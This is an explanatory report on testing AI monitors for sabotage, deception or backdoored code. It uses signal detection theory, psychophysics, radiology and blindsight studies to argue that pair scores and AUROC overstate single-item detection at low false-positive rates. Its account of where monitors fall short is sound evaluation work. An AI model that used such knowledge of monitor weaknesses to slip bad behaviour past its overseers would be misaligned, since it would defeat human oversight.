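# Forced-choice and single-item tests of AI monitors: why pairwise scores overstate detection ability

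## What is the difference between a forced-choice test and a single-item judgment?

A monitor is a model, a probe (a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations) or a person that examines an AI system's outputs, reasoning or activations for bad behaviour, such as sabotage or deception. Researchers can test a monitor in two ways. In a forced-choice test, or 2AFC ("two-alternative forced choice"), they show it two items, exactly one of them bad, and ask which one is bad. For a single-item judgment, they show it one item and ask whether it is bad. Monitors tend to score higher on the forced-choice test, but most monitors in use judge single items, most of which are harmless.

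Suppose a company asks a code reviewer to look for backdoors, which are hidden functions that let an attacker in or that switch on in response to a secret input. In a forced-choice test, the reviewer gets two versions of a billing program, is told that one of them has a backdoor, and has to pick which one. In a single-item judgment, the reviewer gets one program and has to decide whether it has a backdoor.

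In a forced-choice test, the reviewer gets two versions of the code and knows that exactly one has a backdoor. If both look innocent, the reviewer picks the more suspicious one, and even a blind guess is right half the time. If the reviewer can show that version A is clean, version B must have the backdoor, so there is no need to read it. The two versions are also a matched pair, meaning a bad item and a good item made from the same task or text, so the reviewer can compare them and read only the lines that differ.

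On Tuesday the reviewer sees only one program, with no honest version to compare it with. An odd network call could be the backdoor, or it could be how this programmer always writes. The reviewer has to decide how odd the code must be before flagging it, and nobody has said whether one program in two hides a backdoor or one in a million.

### Measuring yes-or-no decisions

A yes-or-no decision about one program can turn out in four ways. The reviewer can flag a backdoored program (a true positive) or pass it (a false negative), and can flag a clean program (a false positive) or pass it (a true negative). Psychologists call these hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Say the reviewer works through 100 programs, 20 of which hide a backdoor:

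| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The **true-positive rate** is the share of bad items that the reviewer flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of good items that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The **base rate**, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are bad, here 20%. **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The true- and false-positive rates each use a single row of the table, so they don't depend on the mix of good and bad items. Precision uses both rows, and it falls as bad items get rarer even if the reviewer's true- and false-positive rates stay the same.

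Percent correct looks simpler than any of these but misleads more easily. This reviewer is right about 88 programs, but someone who passed every program without reading it would be right about 80. Percent correct is also misleading when the test includes only bad items. The article on signal detection theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. This person scores 100% but may not remember any of the faces.

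A detector's **threshold** is the level of suspicion above which it says "bad". Psychologists call it the criterion. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy imagines someone on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps and sees a vague outline. The person combines this evidence into a single number and decides that somebody is there if the number is large enough. How large it has to be depends on the person's expectations and the consequences of a mistake, so someone waiting for a friend needs only a faint hint. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners have reasons to set the threshold in either direction. Missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, which argues for a low threshold, but bombs are rare, which argues for a high one.

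Lowering the threshold raises the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate together, so neither of them alone measures ability. **Sensitivity**, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is meant to. It is the distance between the average suspicion given to bad items and the average given to good ones, in standard deviations. If both sets of suspicion levels follow bell curves of equal width, then

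d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate),

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer in the table this gives 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for the true-positive rate. Here it always means d′.)

OECS illustrates the value of this extra step with two hypothetical participants in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakenly says yes to 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but says yes to half of the new ones. With equal numbers of old and new faces, they score 84% and 74% correct, but d′ is about 2 for both because their memories are equally good and only their thresholds differ. The formula fails when a detector makes no errors of one kind, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual fix is to count half an error, so zero false positives among 25 good items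 becomes a rate of 2%.

**AUROC** summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The detector gives each item a suspicion score, and the tester lowers the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The resulting curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, and AUROC is the area under it. People can produce such a curve too. Landy explains that answers on a five-step confidence scale give four possible thresholds and so four points on the curve.

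A tiny case shows what the area means. A monitor scores two programs for suspicion from 0 to 100, each in a clean and a backdoored version:

| | Clean version | Backdoored version |
|---|---|---|
| Billing program | 20 | 30 |
| Remote-access tool | 70 | 80 |

With the threshold at 75, the monitor catches one of the two backdoors and raises no false alarms. At 50 it still catches one but also flags a clean program. At 25 it catches both, with the same false alarm. The area under the resulting steps is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75. Counting pairs gives the same number. There are four pairs of one backdoored and one clean program, and the backdoored program scores higher in all but one, where the backdoored billing program scores 30 and the clean remote-access tool scores 70. In general, AUROC equals the chance that a random bad item scores above a random good one, with ties counting half. Landy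 calls the equality "fairly unobvious" and sketches a proof that the area also equals the accuracy of an observer who sees a bad and a good item together and picks the one with the stronger evidence.

The pairs have to be random, though. If the tester compares each backdoored program only with its own clean version, the monitor is right both times and gets a perfect score, even though the best threshold classifies only three of the four programs correctly.

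### What the detector sees and how the tester scores it

In that example, the monitor scored each program alone, and the tester compared the scores afterwards. The term "pairwise" therefore conflates the choice of what to show the detector with the choice of how to use its answers.

| | Tester holds each answer to a threshold | Tester ranks a bad item against a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sees one item | A monitor reads one program and flags it if suspicion passes 50. This is the single-item judgment. | A monitor scores programs one by one, and the tester counts how often bad ones outscore good ones. This is AUROC. |
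| Detector sees two items | A reviewer reads a new program beside an older, trusted version and says whether the new one hides a backdoor. Possibly it does not. | A reviewer reads two versions, knows that exactly one hides a backdoor, and picks it. This is 2AFC. |

*The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019) draws a similar distinction for perception experiments. It classifies methods by how many stimulus magnitudes the observer can judge in each trial, and treats the response format separately. One of its examples, the same–different task, belongs in the same cell of the table as the reviewer with a trusted older version. In this task, the observer sees two patterns and says whether they look equal. Two noisy impressions almost never match exactly, so an observer who reported any difference at all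 would say "different" almost every time. People do say "same", so they must be applying a threshold to the size of the difference. The reviewer is in the same position, with a trusted version to compare against but no guarantee that anything is wrong.

A two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test gives the observer two items to compare and a guarantee that one of them contains the target. In *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which the observer sees images side by side and has to say which one contains the target. They were interested in passport fraud, including photographs that blend two people's faces. A border guard has the passport photograph and the traveller, but no untouched copy of the photograph to compare it with.

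AUROC falls between a forced-choice test and a single-item judgment. The monitor scores each item on its own, as it does in use. But the tester then compares the ranking of those scores with the true labels, without having to choose a threshold. A monitor with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly if its operators set the threshold in the wrong place.

### Loose uses of "2AFC"

The term "forced choice" can mislead anyone comparing published numbers, because it sounds as if it covers any test in which people have to answer. *How to determine hands' vibration perception thresholds*, a systematic review, counts a yes-or-no question about whether a vibration was perceptible as a form of two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). *Some students are more equal*, which studies how well students recognise authors' names, uses "2afc" for a test in which students rate each name separately, using four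 boxes that range from "certainly an author" to "certainly not an author". Nichols and colleagues state that they use "forced-choice" broadly, to include single items with two possible answers, and Landy gives "single-interval, forced-choice detection" as another name for the yes-no task.

A note on the website of FrACT (2026), a computer test of eyesight, objects to this habit because the alternatives in a forced choice must have equal standing, like left and right. "Seen" and "not seen" do not, because a cautious person and a bold one will answer differently about the same faint light. A single item can meet this rule. An optician who shows one ring with a gap in any of eight directions is running a forced-choice test with eight alternatives. But "backdoored" and "clean" do not have equal standing. In this report, 2AFC always means two items, exactly one of them bad, and a yes-or-no answer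 about one item is a single-item judgment even when the detector has to give one.

### Origins in the study of perception

The forced-choice method comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field with a book in 1860, had people lift two weights and say which felt heavier. He called this the method of right and wrong cases. *Visual Psychophysics* (Solomon, 2013) notes that he refused credit for inventing any of the methods he classified. *Psychophysical Methods* (Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein) traces forced choice to Bergmann, who in 1858 stopped asking people whether they could see a striped pattern and had them name its orientation instead. (Bergmann showed one pattern at a time, so the first forced-choice test was not a 2AFC in the sense used here.) The idea was revived almost a century later, when *Studies of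 psychophysical methods for measuring visual thresholds* (Blackwell, 1952) compared procedures and recommended a forced choice between time intervals over the usual reports of "yes" and "no". Two years later, *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) used a single theory to derive what both kinds of experiment should show.

Forced choice was attractive because it takes the threshold out of the measurement. *Alternative designs*, a UNSW teaching page, explains that an observer who compares two impressions and picks the stronger needs no criterion. The experimenter can therefore use percent correct, and a cautious observer and a bold one who are equally able to tell the items apart should get about the same score. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that people may still favour one position, such as the left-hand item, which is why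 experimenters shuffle the order.

The two methods can give very different results. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein describe people who first adjust a light until they can only just see it. The experimenter then flashes the light above or below a fixed point, and they must say where it appeared. They are often right every time, though they feel they are guessing. With the light somewhat dimmer, they still choose correctly in 70 to 75 percent of trials, although they say they see nothing. Those reports alone would suggest that they cannot detect the light at all.

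Forced-choice tests remove the decision threshold, which suits vision researchers who treat it as a nuisance, but a monitor in use needs one because it gets a single item and must flag it or let it pass. Theory gives part of the conversion between the two tasks: for an ideal observer, d′ for a pair is the square root of two times d′ for a single item. This doesn't account for the help that comes from comparing two matched items, where the threshold is set, or the base rate. A monitor's success at picking the bad item in 90% of pairs is therefore not enough, alone, to predict how it will handle a single item.

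## Why does the same detector score higher on pairs than on single items?

Comparing two programs is easier than comparing one with a threshold, even if the reviewer learns nothing about the first program from the second. The advantage is modest when the pairs are random but can be very large when they are matched.

### Two bell curves

The detector has some level of suspicion, x, about each item. This level varies among good items, because some honest code is strange and the detector's impressions are noisy, and it varies among bad items too. The standard model in detection theory assumes that x follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) for good items and another of the same width, but with a higher mean, for bad items. If x is measured in standard deviations from the average good item, both curves have standard deviation 1, the good curve has mean 0, and the bad curve has mean d′.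 In this model, d′ alone describes the detector's ability.

The function Φ (the Greek capital phi) converts d′ into percentages. Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies to the left of t, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. Φ reverses the function z from the formula for d′. If a normally distributed quantity averages t standard deviations above a cut-off, a single draw exceeds the cut-off with probability Φ(t).

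Now take a test of single items in which half the items are bad and both kinds of error cost the same. The best threshold lies where the curves cross, halfway between the means, at d′/2. The average bad item is d′/2 above this threshold, so the detector flags a share Φ(d′/2) of the bad items. The average good item is d′/2 below it, so the detector passes the same share of the good items. Therefore

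single-item accuracy = Φ(d′/2).

In a forced-choice test, the detector picks whichever item has the higher x. It is right if the difference x(bad) − x(good) is above zero. On average, this difference is d′. Each of the two levels has a variance of 1, and variances of independent quantities add up even when one quantity is subtracted from the other, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Its average is therefore d′/√2 standard deviations above zero, and

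forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′/√2).

The pair test moves the detector from d′/2 to d′/√2, an improvement by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. A threshold sits only halfway between the average suspicion levels of good and bad items, while the good item in a pair sits, on average, the full distance from the bad one. The good item's level is uncertain, unlike a fixed threshold, but this raises the noise by only 41% while the distance doubles. Landy gets the same factor by plotting the suspicion of the first item against that of the second. The pairs form two round clouds, centred at (d′, 0) and (0, d′), and the centres are √2 × d′ apart.

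For a detector with a d′ of 1, the formulas give 69% on single items and 76% on pairs. The gap is largest, at about 8 points, when d′ is about 1.7 and the detector gets 80% of single items and 88% of pairs right. The √2 therefore can't fully explain a detector scoring 20 points higher on pairs than on single items.

The advantage also depends on the detector having degrees of suspicion. Landy describes an alternative family of models in which the observer is always in one of two states, "detect" or "no-detect". Suppose a monitor enters the "detect" state for 80% of bad items and 20% of good ones, and so is right about 80% of single items. In 64% of pairs it detects only the bad item and answers correctly, and in 4% it detects only the good item and answers incorrectly. In the other 32% both items put it in the same state, so it guesses and is right half the time, which adds 16%. The total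 is again 80%. A pair test helps a detector that rates one item slightly more suspicious than another, because a yes-or-no answer discards that small difference.

### A monitor that gets 90% of pairs right

Suppose a monitor picks the bad item in 90% of random pairs. We can find its d′ by inverting the forced-choice formula. On the standard bell curve, 90% of the area lies to the left of 1.28, so d′/√2 is 1.28 and d′ is 1.81. On single items, with the best threshold and equal numbers of good and bad items, the monitor's accuracy is Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.91), or about 82%. That is 18 errors per hundred items, compared with 10 per hundred pairs.

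That threshold, though, gives a false-positive rate of 18%, which is too high for many uses. If the operators accept a rate of only 1%, they have to put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average good item, because 1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The average bad item, at 1.81, is then about 0.5 standard deviations below the threshold, so the monitor catches only the most suspicious-looking 30% or so of bad items.

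| Correct on random pairs | d′ | Correct on single items (best threshold) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.95 | 68% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 82% | 30% | 10% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Even the monitor with a nearly perfect pair score misses one bad item in six at a 1% false-positive rate. This is consistent with its pair score, since both results follow from the same two curves. In a random pair, the bad item only has to look worse than one good item, usually an ordinary one, but to be caught at a 1% false-positive rate it has to look worse than 99% of all good items.

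The mistake is to read the 90% pairwise score as accuracy on single items. The calculation does not inflate d′ itself. If the model holds, a tester who gets a d′ of 1.81 from random pairs would also get 1.81 from the monitor's true- and false-positive rates on single items. Results from human observers have often agreed with this. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, found that the same observers needed almost the same signal strength to reach a d′ of 1 in yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks. However, Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, points out that the √2 relation sometimes fails when people have to discriminate between stimuli.

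A tester can also go wrong by leaving out the √2, which makes d′ too large. If "the second item is bad" counts as a yes, a monitor that gets 90% of pairs right has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The single-item formula then gives 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. That figure measures how well the monitor tells one order of the pair from the other, and dividing it by √2 gives the single-item d′ of 1.81. Favouring one position has the opposite effect if the tester works from overall percent correct. It raises accuracy when the bad item is in that position but lowers it by more when the bad item is in the other, so d′ comes out too small.

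### Why pair accuracy equals AUROC

Many published scores for monitors are AUROCs, and these behave like forced-choice scores, because AUROC equals accuracy on random pairs.

The proof needs only the ROC curve and some counting. Let there be n bad items, and lower the threshold from the top of the scale. Each time it passes the score of a bad item, the true-positive rate rises by 1/n, so the curve steps up by 1/n. To the right of this step, under the curve, lies a horizontal strip of area. Its height is 1/n. It runs from the current false-positive rate to the right-hand edge of the plot, so its width is one minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of good items that score below this bad item. Adding up the strips gives the average, over all bad items, of the share of good items that each one outscores. That is the chance that a random bad item outscores a random good one. For continuous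 scores, the same argument takes one line:

AUROC = ∫ P(good item scores below c) × f(c) dc = P(good item scores below bad item),

where f is the distribution of scores among bad items. If two items tie, the curve climbs diagonally and cuts the corresponding piece of the strip in half, which is why ties count half.

Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit the theorem to David Green, who published it in 1964. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists and stressed that the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions, though it does assume that the pairs are drawn at random.

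In a real case from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated computed tomography (CT) scans from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". In fact, 58 scans were normal and 51 were abnormal, which makes 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in 310. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC was 0.893.

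The published ratings also show how this reader would have done on single scans. If the reader calls a scan abnormal when its rating is "probably abnormal" or worse, they catch 44 of the 51 abnormal scans and raise 13 false alarms among the 58 normal ones. That is 89 correct answers out of 109, or 82%, and no other threshold on the scale does better. So a reader who would get 89% of random pairs right gets at most 82% of single scans right, much as the two bell curves suggest. Even the strictest threshold, which counts only "definitely abnormal" ratings, flags two normal scans, a false-positive rate of 3%. The only way to get a lower rate from these ratings is to flag nothing, so they can't show how many abnormal scans the reader would catch at 1%.

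The theorem holds for any distributions, but converting an AUROC into a true-positive rate, or back, requires an assumption about their shape. A single pair of true-positive and false-positive rates is one point on the ROC curve, and many curves pass through that point. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with a true-positive rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 31%. If both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, the AUROC is 0.92. The estimate is 0.89 using A′, a popular index that researchers adopted because it seemed to assume nothing. Macmillan and Creelman showed that A′ has assumptions of its own, which change with the detector's ability.

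### Matched pairs

The forced-choice formula treats the suspicion levels of the two items as independent, but in a matched pair, whatever the two versions have in common raises or lowers both levels together. For example, a remote-access tool looks suspicious with or without a backdoor, and a billing program looks harmless either way.

To put this into the model, split the suspicion of each item into a shared part, s, and a part of its own, e:

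- x(good) = s + e₁
- x(bad) = d′ + s + e₂

Let s have variance ρ, and let e₁ and e₂ each have variance 1 − ρ. The two levels then have correlation ρ. Each item on its own still has a total variance of 1, so single-item accuracy is Φ(d′/2), exactly as before. In the difference between the two levels, however, s cancels out. What remains is d′ + e₂ − e₁, which has an average of d′ and a variance of 2(1 − ρ). Dividing by the standard deviation gives

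matched-pair accuracy = Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))).

When ρ = 0, this is the formula for random pairs. As ρ approaches 1, accuracy approaches 100% for any d′ above zero. The billing program and the remote-access tool were an extreme case, since the monitor ranked them perfectly within each matched pair.

A weak monitor with a d′ of 1 gets 69% of single items right and 76% of random pairs, but 94% of matched pairs when ρ is 0.8. A tester who converted the 94% with the ordinary √2 formula would get a d′ of 2.24, more than twice the true value. At a 1% false-positive rate, the tester would then predict a true-positive rate of 46%, when the actual rate would be 9%.

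Matched pairs are thus the exception to the rule that d′ from pairs is not inflated. The d′ from a matched-pair test is a correct measure of something: how well the monitor separates two versions of the same program. It doesn't carry over to a monitor that sees one program and has to allow for all the ways in which programs differ. How much of it is lost depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ behind a score of 90% on pairs | d′ on single items | Correct on single items (best threshold) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
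|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random pairs) | 1.81 | 82% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 74% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 66% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 58% | 3% |

A monitor that scores 90% on matched pairs could therefore be useful or barely better than chance on single items, and telling which requires an estimate of ρ. This is the correlation, across pairs, between the monitor's scores for the clean and bad versions, so it is easy to estimate if the monitor gives numerical scores. It can't be estimated from a forced-choice test that records only which item the monitor picked.

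The same gain arises when the monitor scores each program alone and the tester pairs the scores afterwards. Showing both versions at once can add a further advantage, which the formula leaves out, because a reviewer who can focus on the lines that differ has better evidence.

Research on police lineups suggests that people benefit from shared features too. In a lineup, a witness sees several faces at once, which the police choose to fit the general description of the culprit. (It isn't a 2AFC test, because the culprit may be absent.) *Models of lineup memory* argues that the faces should produce correlated memory signals because they share these features. In the model that fitted best in that study, the witness judges each face against the whole set. This model predicts that correlation makes innocent and guilty suspects easier to tell apart. A rival model, which predicts that correlation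 is harmful, fitted very poorly. *Enabling witnesses to actively explore faces and reinstate study-test pose* gives the same correlation as a possible reason why witnesses do better with lineups than with showups, in which they see only one face.

Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022), in *Disentangling Different Aspects of Between-Item Similarity Unveils Evidence Against the Ensemble Model*, dispute the idea that witnesses compare each face with the average of the set. Their objection matters little when there are only two faces, because a witness who subtracts the average of the two signals from each will pick the same face as a witness who takes the stronger signal. In both cases, whatever the two signals share does not affect the choice.

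### Thresholds that are wrong, and thresholds that move

The 82% single-item accuracy for the monitor that gets 90% of pairs right assumed the best possible threshold. If the threshold is one standard deviation too high, the monitor catches only 46% of bad items and flags 3% of good ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 72% of the time. If the threshold is one standard deviation too low, it catches 97% of bad items but flags 54% of good ones, and accuracy is again 72%. In all three cases, it would still get 90% of random pairs right.

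*The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) shows that the threshold also affects how precisely a tester can measure d′. With a neutral threshold, an observer flags 10 of 14 bad items and 4 of 14 good ones. With a laxer threshold, the same observer flags 13 bad items and 9 good ones. The estimated d′ is about 1.1 both times, but the 95% confidence interval for the laxer threshold runs from −0.10 to 2.30. That range includes zero, so the observer might be guessing. The interval for the neutral threshold starts at 0.15. A badly placed threshold therefore reduces the accuracy operators get from a detector and also makes it harder for a tester to find out how well the detector could do with a better threshold.

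Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This seemed mysterious until researchers found that the disagreement arose partly because radiologists were using different thresholds. The profession responded by having radiologists read all images with a low threshold first, then reread the positive ones with a high threshold.

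A threshold can also move from one item to the next. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually the inspectors can still see the faults as well as before but have become more reluctant to report them. Landy cites experiments in which observers' thresholds shifted even within a single block of trials.

In the model, a threshold that wobbles at random is equivalent to extra noise in the suspicion level. If the wobble has a standard deviation of w, the variance that matters for a single item grows from 1 to 1 + w², and

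single-item accuracy = Φ(d′/(2√(1 + w²))).

If the threshold of the 90% monitor varies with a standard deviation of 1, its accuracy on single items falls from 82% to 74%, and its true-positive rate at 1% false positives falls from 30% to 15%, while its pair score stays at 90%. These are the same figures as for matched pairs with ρ = 0.5, and for the same reason. A reviewer who is jumpy today finds both versions of a program more suspicious than usual. That extra suspicion cancels when the reviewer chooses between them, just as the oddness of a remote-access tool does, but it still affects the reviewer's judgment of a single item.

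Unlike a misplaced threshold, a wobbling one lowers the d′ that a tester calculates from single items, here from 1.81 to 1.28. The tester could easily mistake this drop for a lack of ability. If software compares a numerical score with a fixed cut-off, the cut-off doesn't wobble, but the monitor may still score inconsistently, giving the same program 40 on one run and 60 on the next. Because that inconsistency is in the scores themselves, it lowers the AUROC as well.

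### The same AUROC with different curves

These figures depend on the two bell curves being equally wide, an assumption that Stanislaw and Todorov call "particularly suspect" for some yes-or-no tasks. According to *Greater target or lure variability*, the vast majority of studies of recognition memory have found that familiarity varies more among items people have seen before than among new ones. In *Contrast discrimination*, Solomon (2007) estimated that the standard deviation of visual signals grows by 0.09 to 0.21 for each unit increase in their average. Backdoors could easily vary in the same way, with some crude and others very well hidden.

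If bad items have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, while good items keep their average of 0 and standard deviation of 1, the difference within a random pair has a variance of 1 + σ². So

AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)).

Different combinations of μ and σ can therefore give the same AUROC. For example, a monitor with μ = 2.87 and σ = 2 has an AUROC of 0.90, and so does one with μ = 1.43 and σ = 0.5. For the first monitor, bad items vary a lot, so some look blatant and others look innocent. For the second, nearly all bad items look moderately suspicious and hardly any look blatant.

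With the threshold at 2.33, both monitors flag 1% of good items. The first catches 61% of bad items because its average bad item scores above the threshold. The second catches 4% because its average bad item scores 0.9 below the threshold, which is almost two standard deviations of its narrow bad-item curve. A monitor with the same AUROC and curves of equal width would catch 30%. If the widths are wrong, the true-positive rate in the worked example could therefore be about half the actual rate or eight times it.

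If the operators can tolerate a false-positive rate of 30%, the second monitor is better, catching 97% of bad items while the first catches 88%. The ROC curves cross, but the equal areas under them don't show this, so a tester needs to know the true-positive rate at the false-positive rate the operators will use. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a guide for radiologists, treats this figure as a separate summary alongside the area.

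## Do human observers behave as the theory predicts?

The √2 formula assumes that people pick whichever item makes the stronger impression, without favouring either position, and that judging two items doesn't make their impression of either one less precise. Psychologists call this the difference model, and they check it by giving the same people both forced-choice and single-item tests.

Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, studied the version in which the two items appear one after the other and the observer says which interval contained the target. They re-analysed seventeen earlier experiments from three laboratories and then ran one of their own, in which observers took the usual two-interval test and also did a task that asked for a separate yes-or-no judgment on each interval. Both tasks had the same timing, so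 timing couldn't explain any difference between the results.

They assessed four common claims. They found little evidence that the two-interval test is unbiased or that its structure leaves sensitivity unchanged. They rejected the other two claims, which concern the √2 advantage over yes-or-no judgments, but only for their own single experiment. Other experiments have contradicted this result. Lesmes and colleagues, for instance, got nearly the same thresholds from both tasks.

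A difference in scores between the two tasks is hard to interpret, partly because they make different demands on attention and memory. Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, avoided this problem by studying only forced choice. They hid the images in random visual noise and worked out, over thousands of trials, which patches of noise had pushed each observer towards one answer or the other. This gave them a template of what the observer was looking for. They matched the template to every image to estimate the strength of its evidence, then plotted the observer's choices against the strengths of the two images in each trial. On this plot, the line separating the two answers is diagonal if the observer compares the images, and vertical or horizontal if the observer ignores one of them.

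In Pritchett and Murray's first experiment, three observers each made 9,900 judgments about whether a black or a white disk had come first. The line was diagonal for all three, which indicates that they compared the disks. In another experiment, nine observers each made about 10,000 judgments about which of two side-by-side disks had the higher contrast. The line was diagonal again, but it was blurred where the evidence in both disks was weak, so the observers compared faint disks less reliably than the difference model allows. None of the standard models predicts this blurring. Pritchett and Murray suggest that these observers were also picking up noise from irrelevant parts of the image, which would interfere with weak signals more than with strong ones.

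### Favouring one interval

Many observers do better when the target is in one interval than in the other. This is called interval bias, and the usual explanation is that the observer needs less evidence to name one interval than the other.

An observer with a d′ of 1 should get 76% of random pairs right in either order. Suppose this observer says "second" unless the first impression is stronger by at least half a standard deviation. The observer is then right 86% of the time when the target comes second and 64% when it comes first, for an average of 75%. The 22-point gap between the two orders therefore lowers the overall score by only about one point, and a tester who works from that score gets a d′ of 0.94 instead of 1. Looking at one order alone would be much more misleading. As Lesmes and colleagues point out, even an observer with no sensitivity scores above 50% when the target is in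 the favoured interval.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana propose a different explanation in *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010). They suggest that observers sometimes find the two impressions too similar to decide between, and then guess, often with a preference for one answer. Suppose the observer in the example is undecided whenever the impressions differ by less than half a standard deviation, which happens in 22% of trials. If the observer always guesses "second" in these trials, the scores are again 86% and 64%. If the observer guesses each answer equally often, the score is 75% in both orders, which shows no bias but is still one percentage point lower than it would be without guessing.

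In *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana re-analysed published experiments and found that order effects were strong and common. The two explanations fitted the forced-choice data equally well, whether or not an order effect was visible, but gave different estimates of what the observers could perceive. They recommend letting observers say that they can't decide. When they re-analysed data from experiments that had allowed this answer, the results supported the indecision account. That account can't be true of everyone, though, since Pritchett and Murray found little or no sign of a guessing zone in the observers who judged black and white disks.

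A tester also can't assume that the bias will always have the same direction. In the experiments in *Contradictory behavioral biases* (2014), people compared the pitch of two tones, one of which was a fixed reference. They did better with the reference second when it was always the lower tone, but better with it first when it could be either lower or higher.

### Blindsight

Interval bias makes people look slightly worse at forced choice than they are. But in blindsight, the most striking failure of the √2 rule, people do better at forced choice than the rule predicts. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when an experimenter makes them choose, they can often say correctly where something in that area is or what it looks like.

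Sceptics suggested that blindsight patients might just be setting a very high threshold for saying that they see a light. Healthy people can also locate lights that they say they can't see, because only the yes-or-no question involves a threshold. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested this explanation with a patient who was blind in half of his visual field. They gave him yes-or-no and forced-choice detection tasks with the same stimulus and measured his sensitivity separately from his threshold. His sensitivity was significantly higher in the forced-choice task, which was not the case for people with normal vision.

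The result depended on the kind of target in later experiments, which Azzopardi and Cowey reported a year afterwards in *Blindsight and visual awareness*. A patient was more sensitive to static targets in forced choice, but equally sensitive to moving targets in both tasks. His threshold also differed enough between the tasks to make the raw scores look like blindsight. The sceptics' explanation was therefore enough to account for the results with moving targets, but not with static ones. Michel and Lau add in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that the √2 relation held well in the healthy part of the patient's visual field.

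One patient is weak evidence, but Yoshida and Isa's *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015) found the same pattern in two macaques after surgeons had removed the primary visual cortex on one side. In the forced-choice task, a target appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-or-no task, some trials had no target, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still when there was none. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session with identical targets. As a control, they also did both tasks with very faint targets on the healthy side.

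| | Correct in forced choice | Targets the monkey should find in the yes-or-no task | Targets it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged side, monkey T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Damaged side, monkey A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Healthy side, faint targets, monkey T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Healthy side, faint targets, monkey A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The expected figures come from a correction for guessing. A monkey that gets 93.8% right presumably saw the target in 87.6% of trials and guessed in the other 12.4%, getting half of those right. The monkeys found about as many faint targets as this predicts, or slightly more, on the healthy side, but far fewer on the damaged side.

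These percentages don't yet rule out a high threshold. In the model with two equally wide bell curves, a score of 93.8% on pairs implies a d′ of 2.18. If a monkey with that d′ sets its threshold 2.18 standard deviations above the average empty trial, it finds half of the targets and raises false alarms in only 1.5% of the empty trials. A cautious monkey with good sensitivity could therefore have produced numbers like those in the table.

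Yoshida and Isa ruled out this possibility by varying the share of trials that contained a target, in blocks of more than 100 trials, to make the monkeys change their thresholds. The monkeys moved their eyes more readily when targets were common than when they were rare. Each block gave one point on the ROC curve, and the points traced out the whole curve over 6,043 trials for one monkey and 4,452 for the other. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve but can't lower the curve. On the damaged side, the yes-or-no curve gave a significantly lower sensitivity than forced choice in both monkeys, although it was still above zero. With faint targets on the healthy side, there was no significant difference. The monkeys leaned towards "yes" on the damaged side when half of the trials had a target, so they weren't being especially cautious there.

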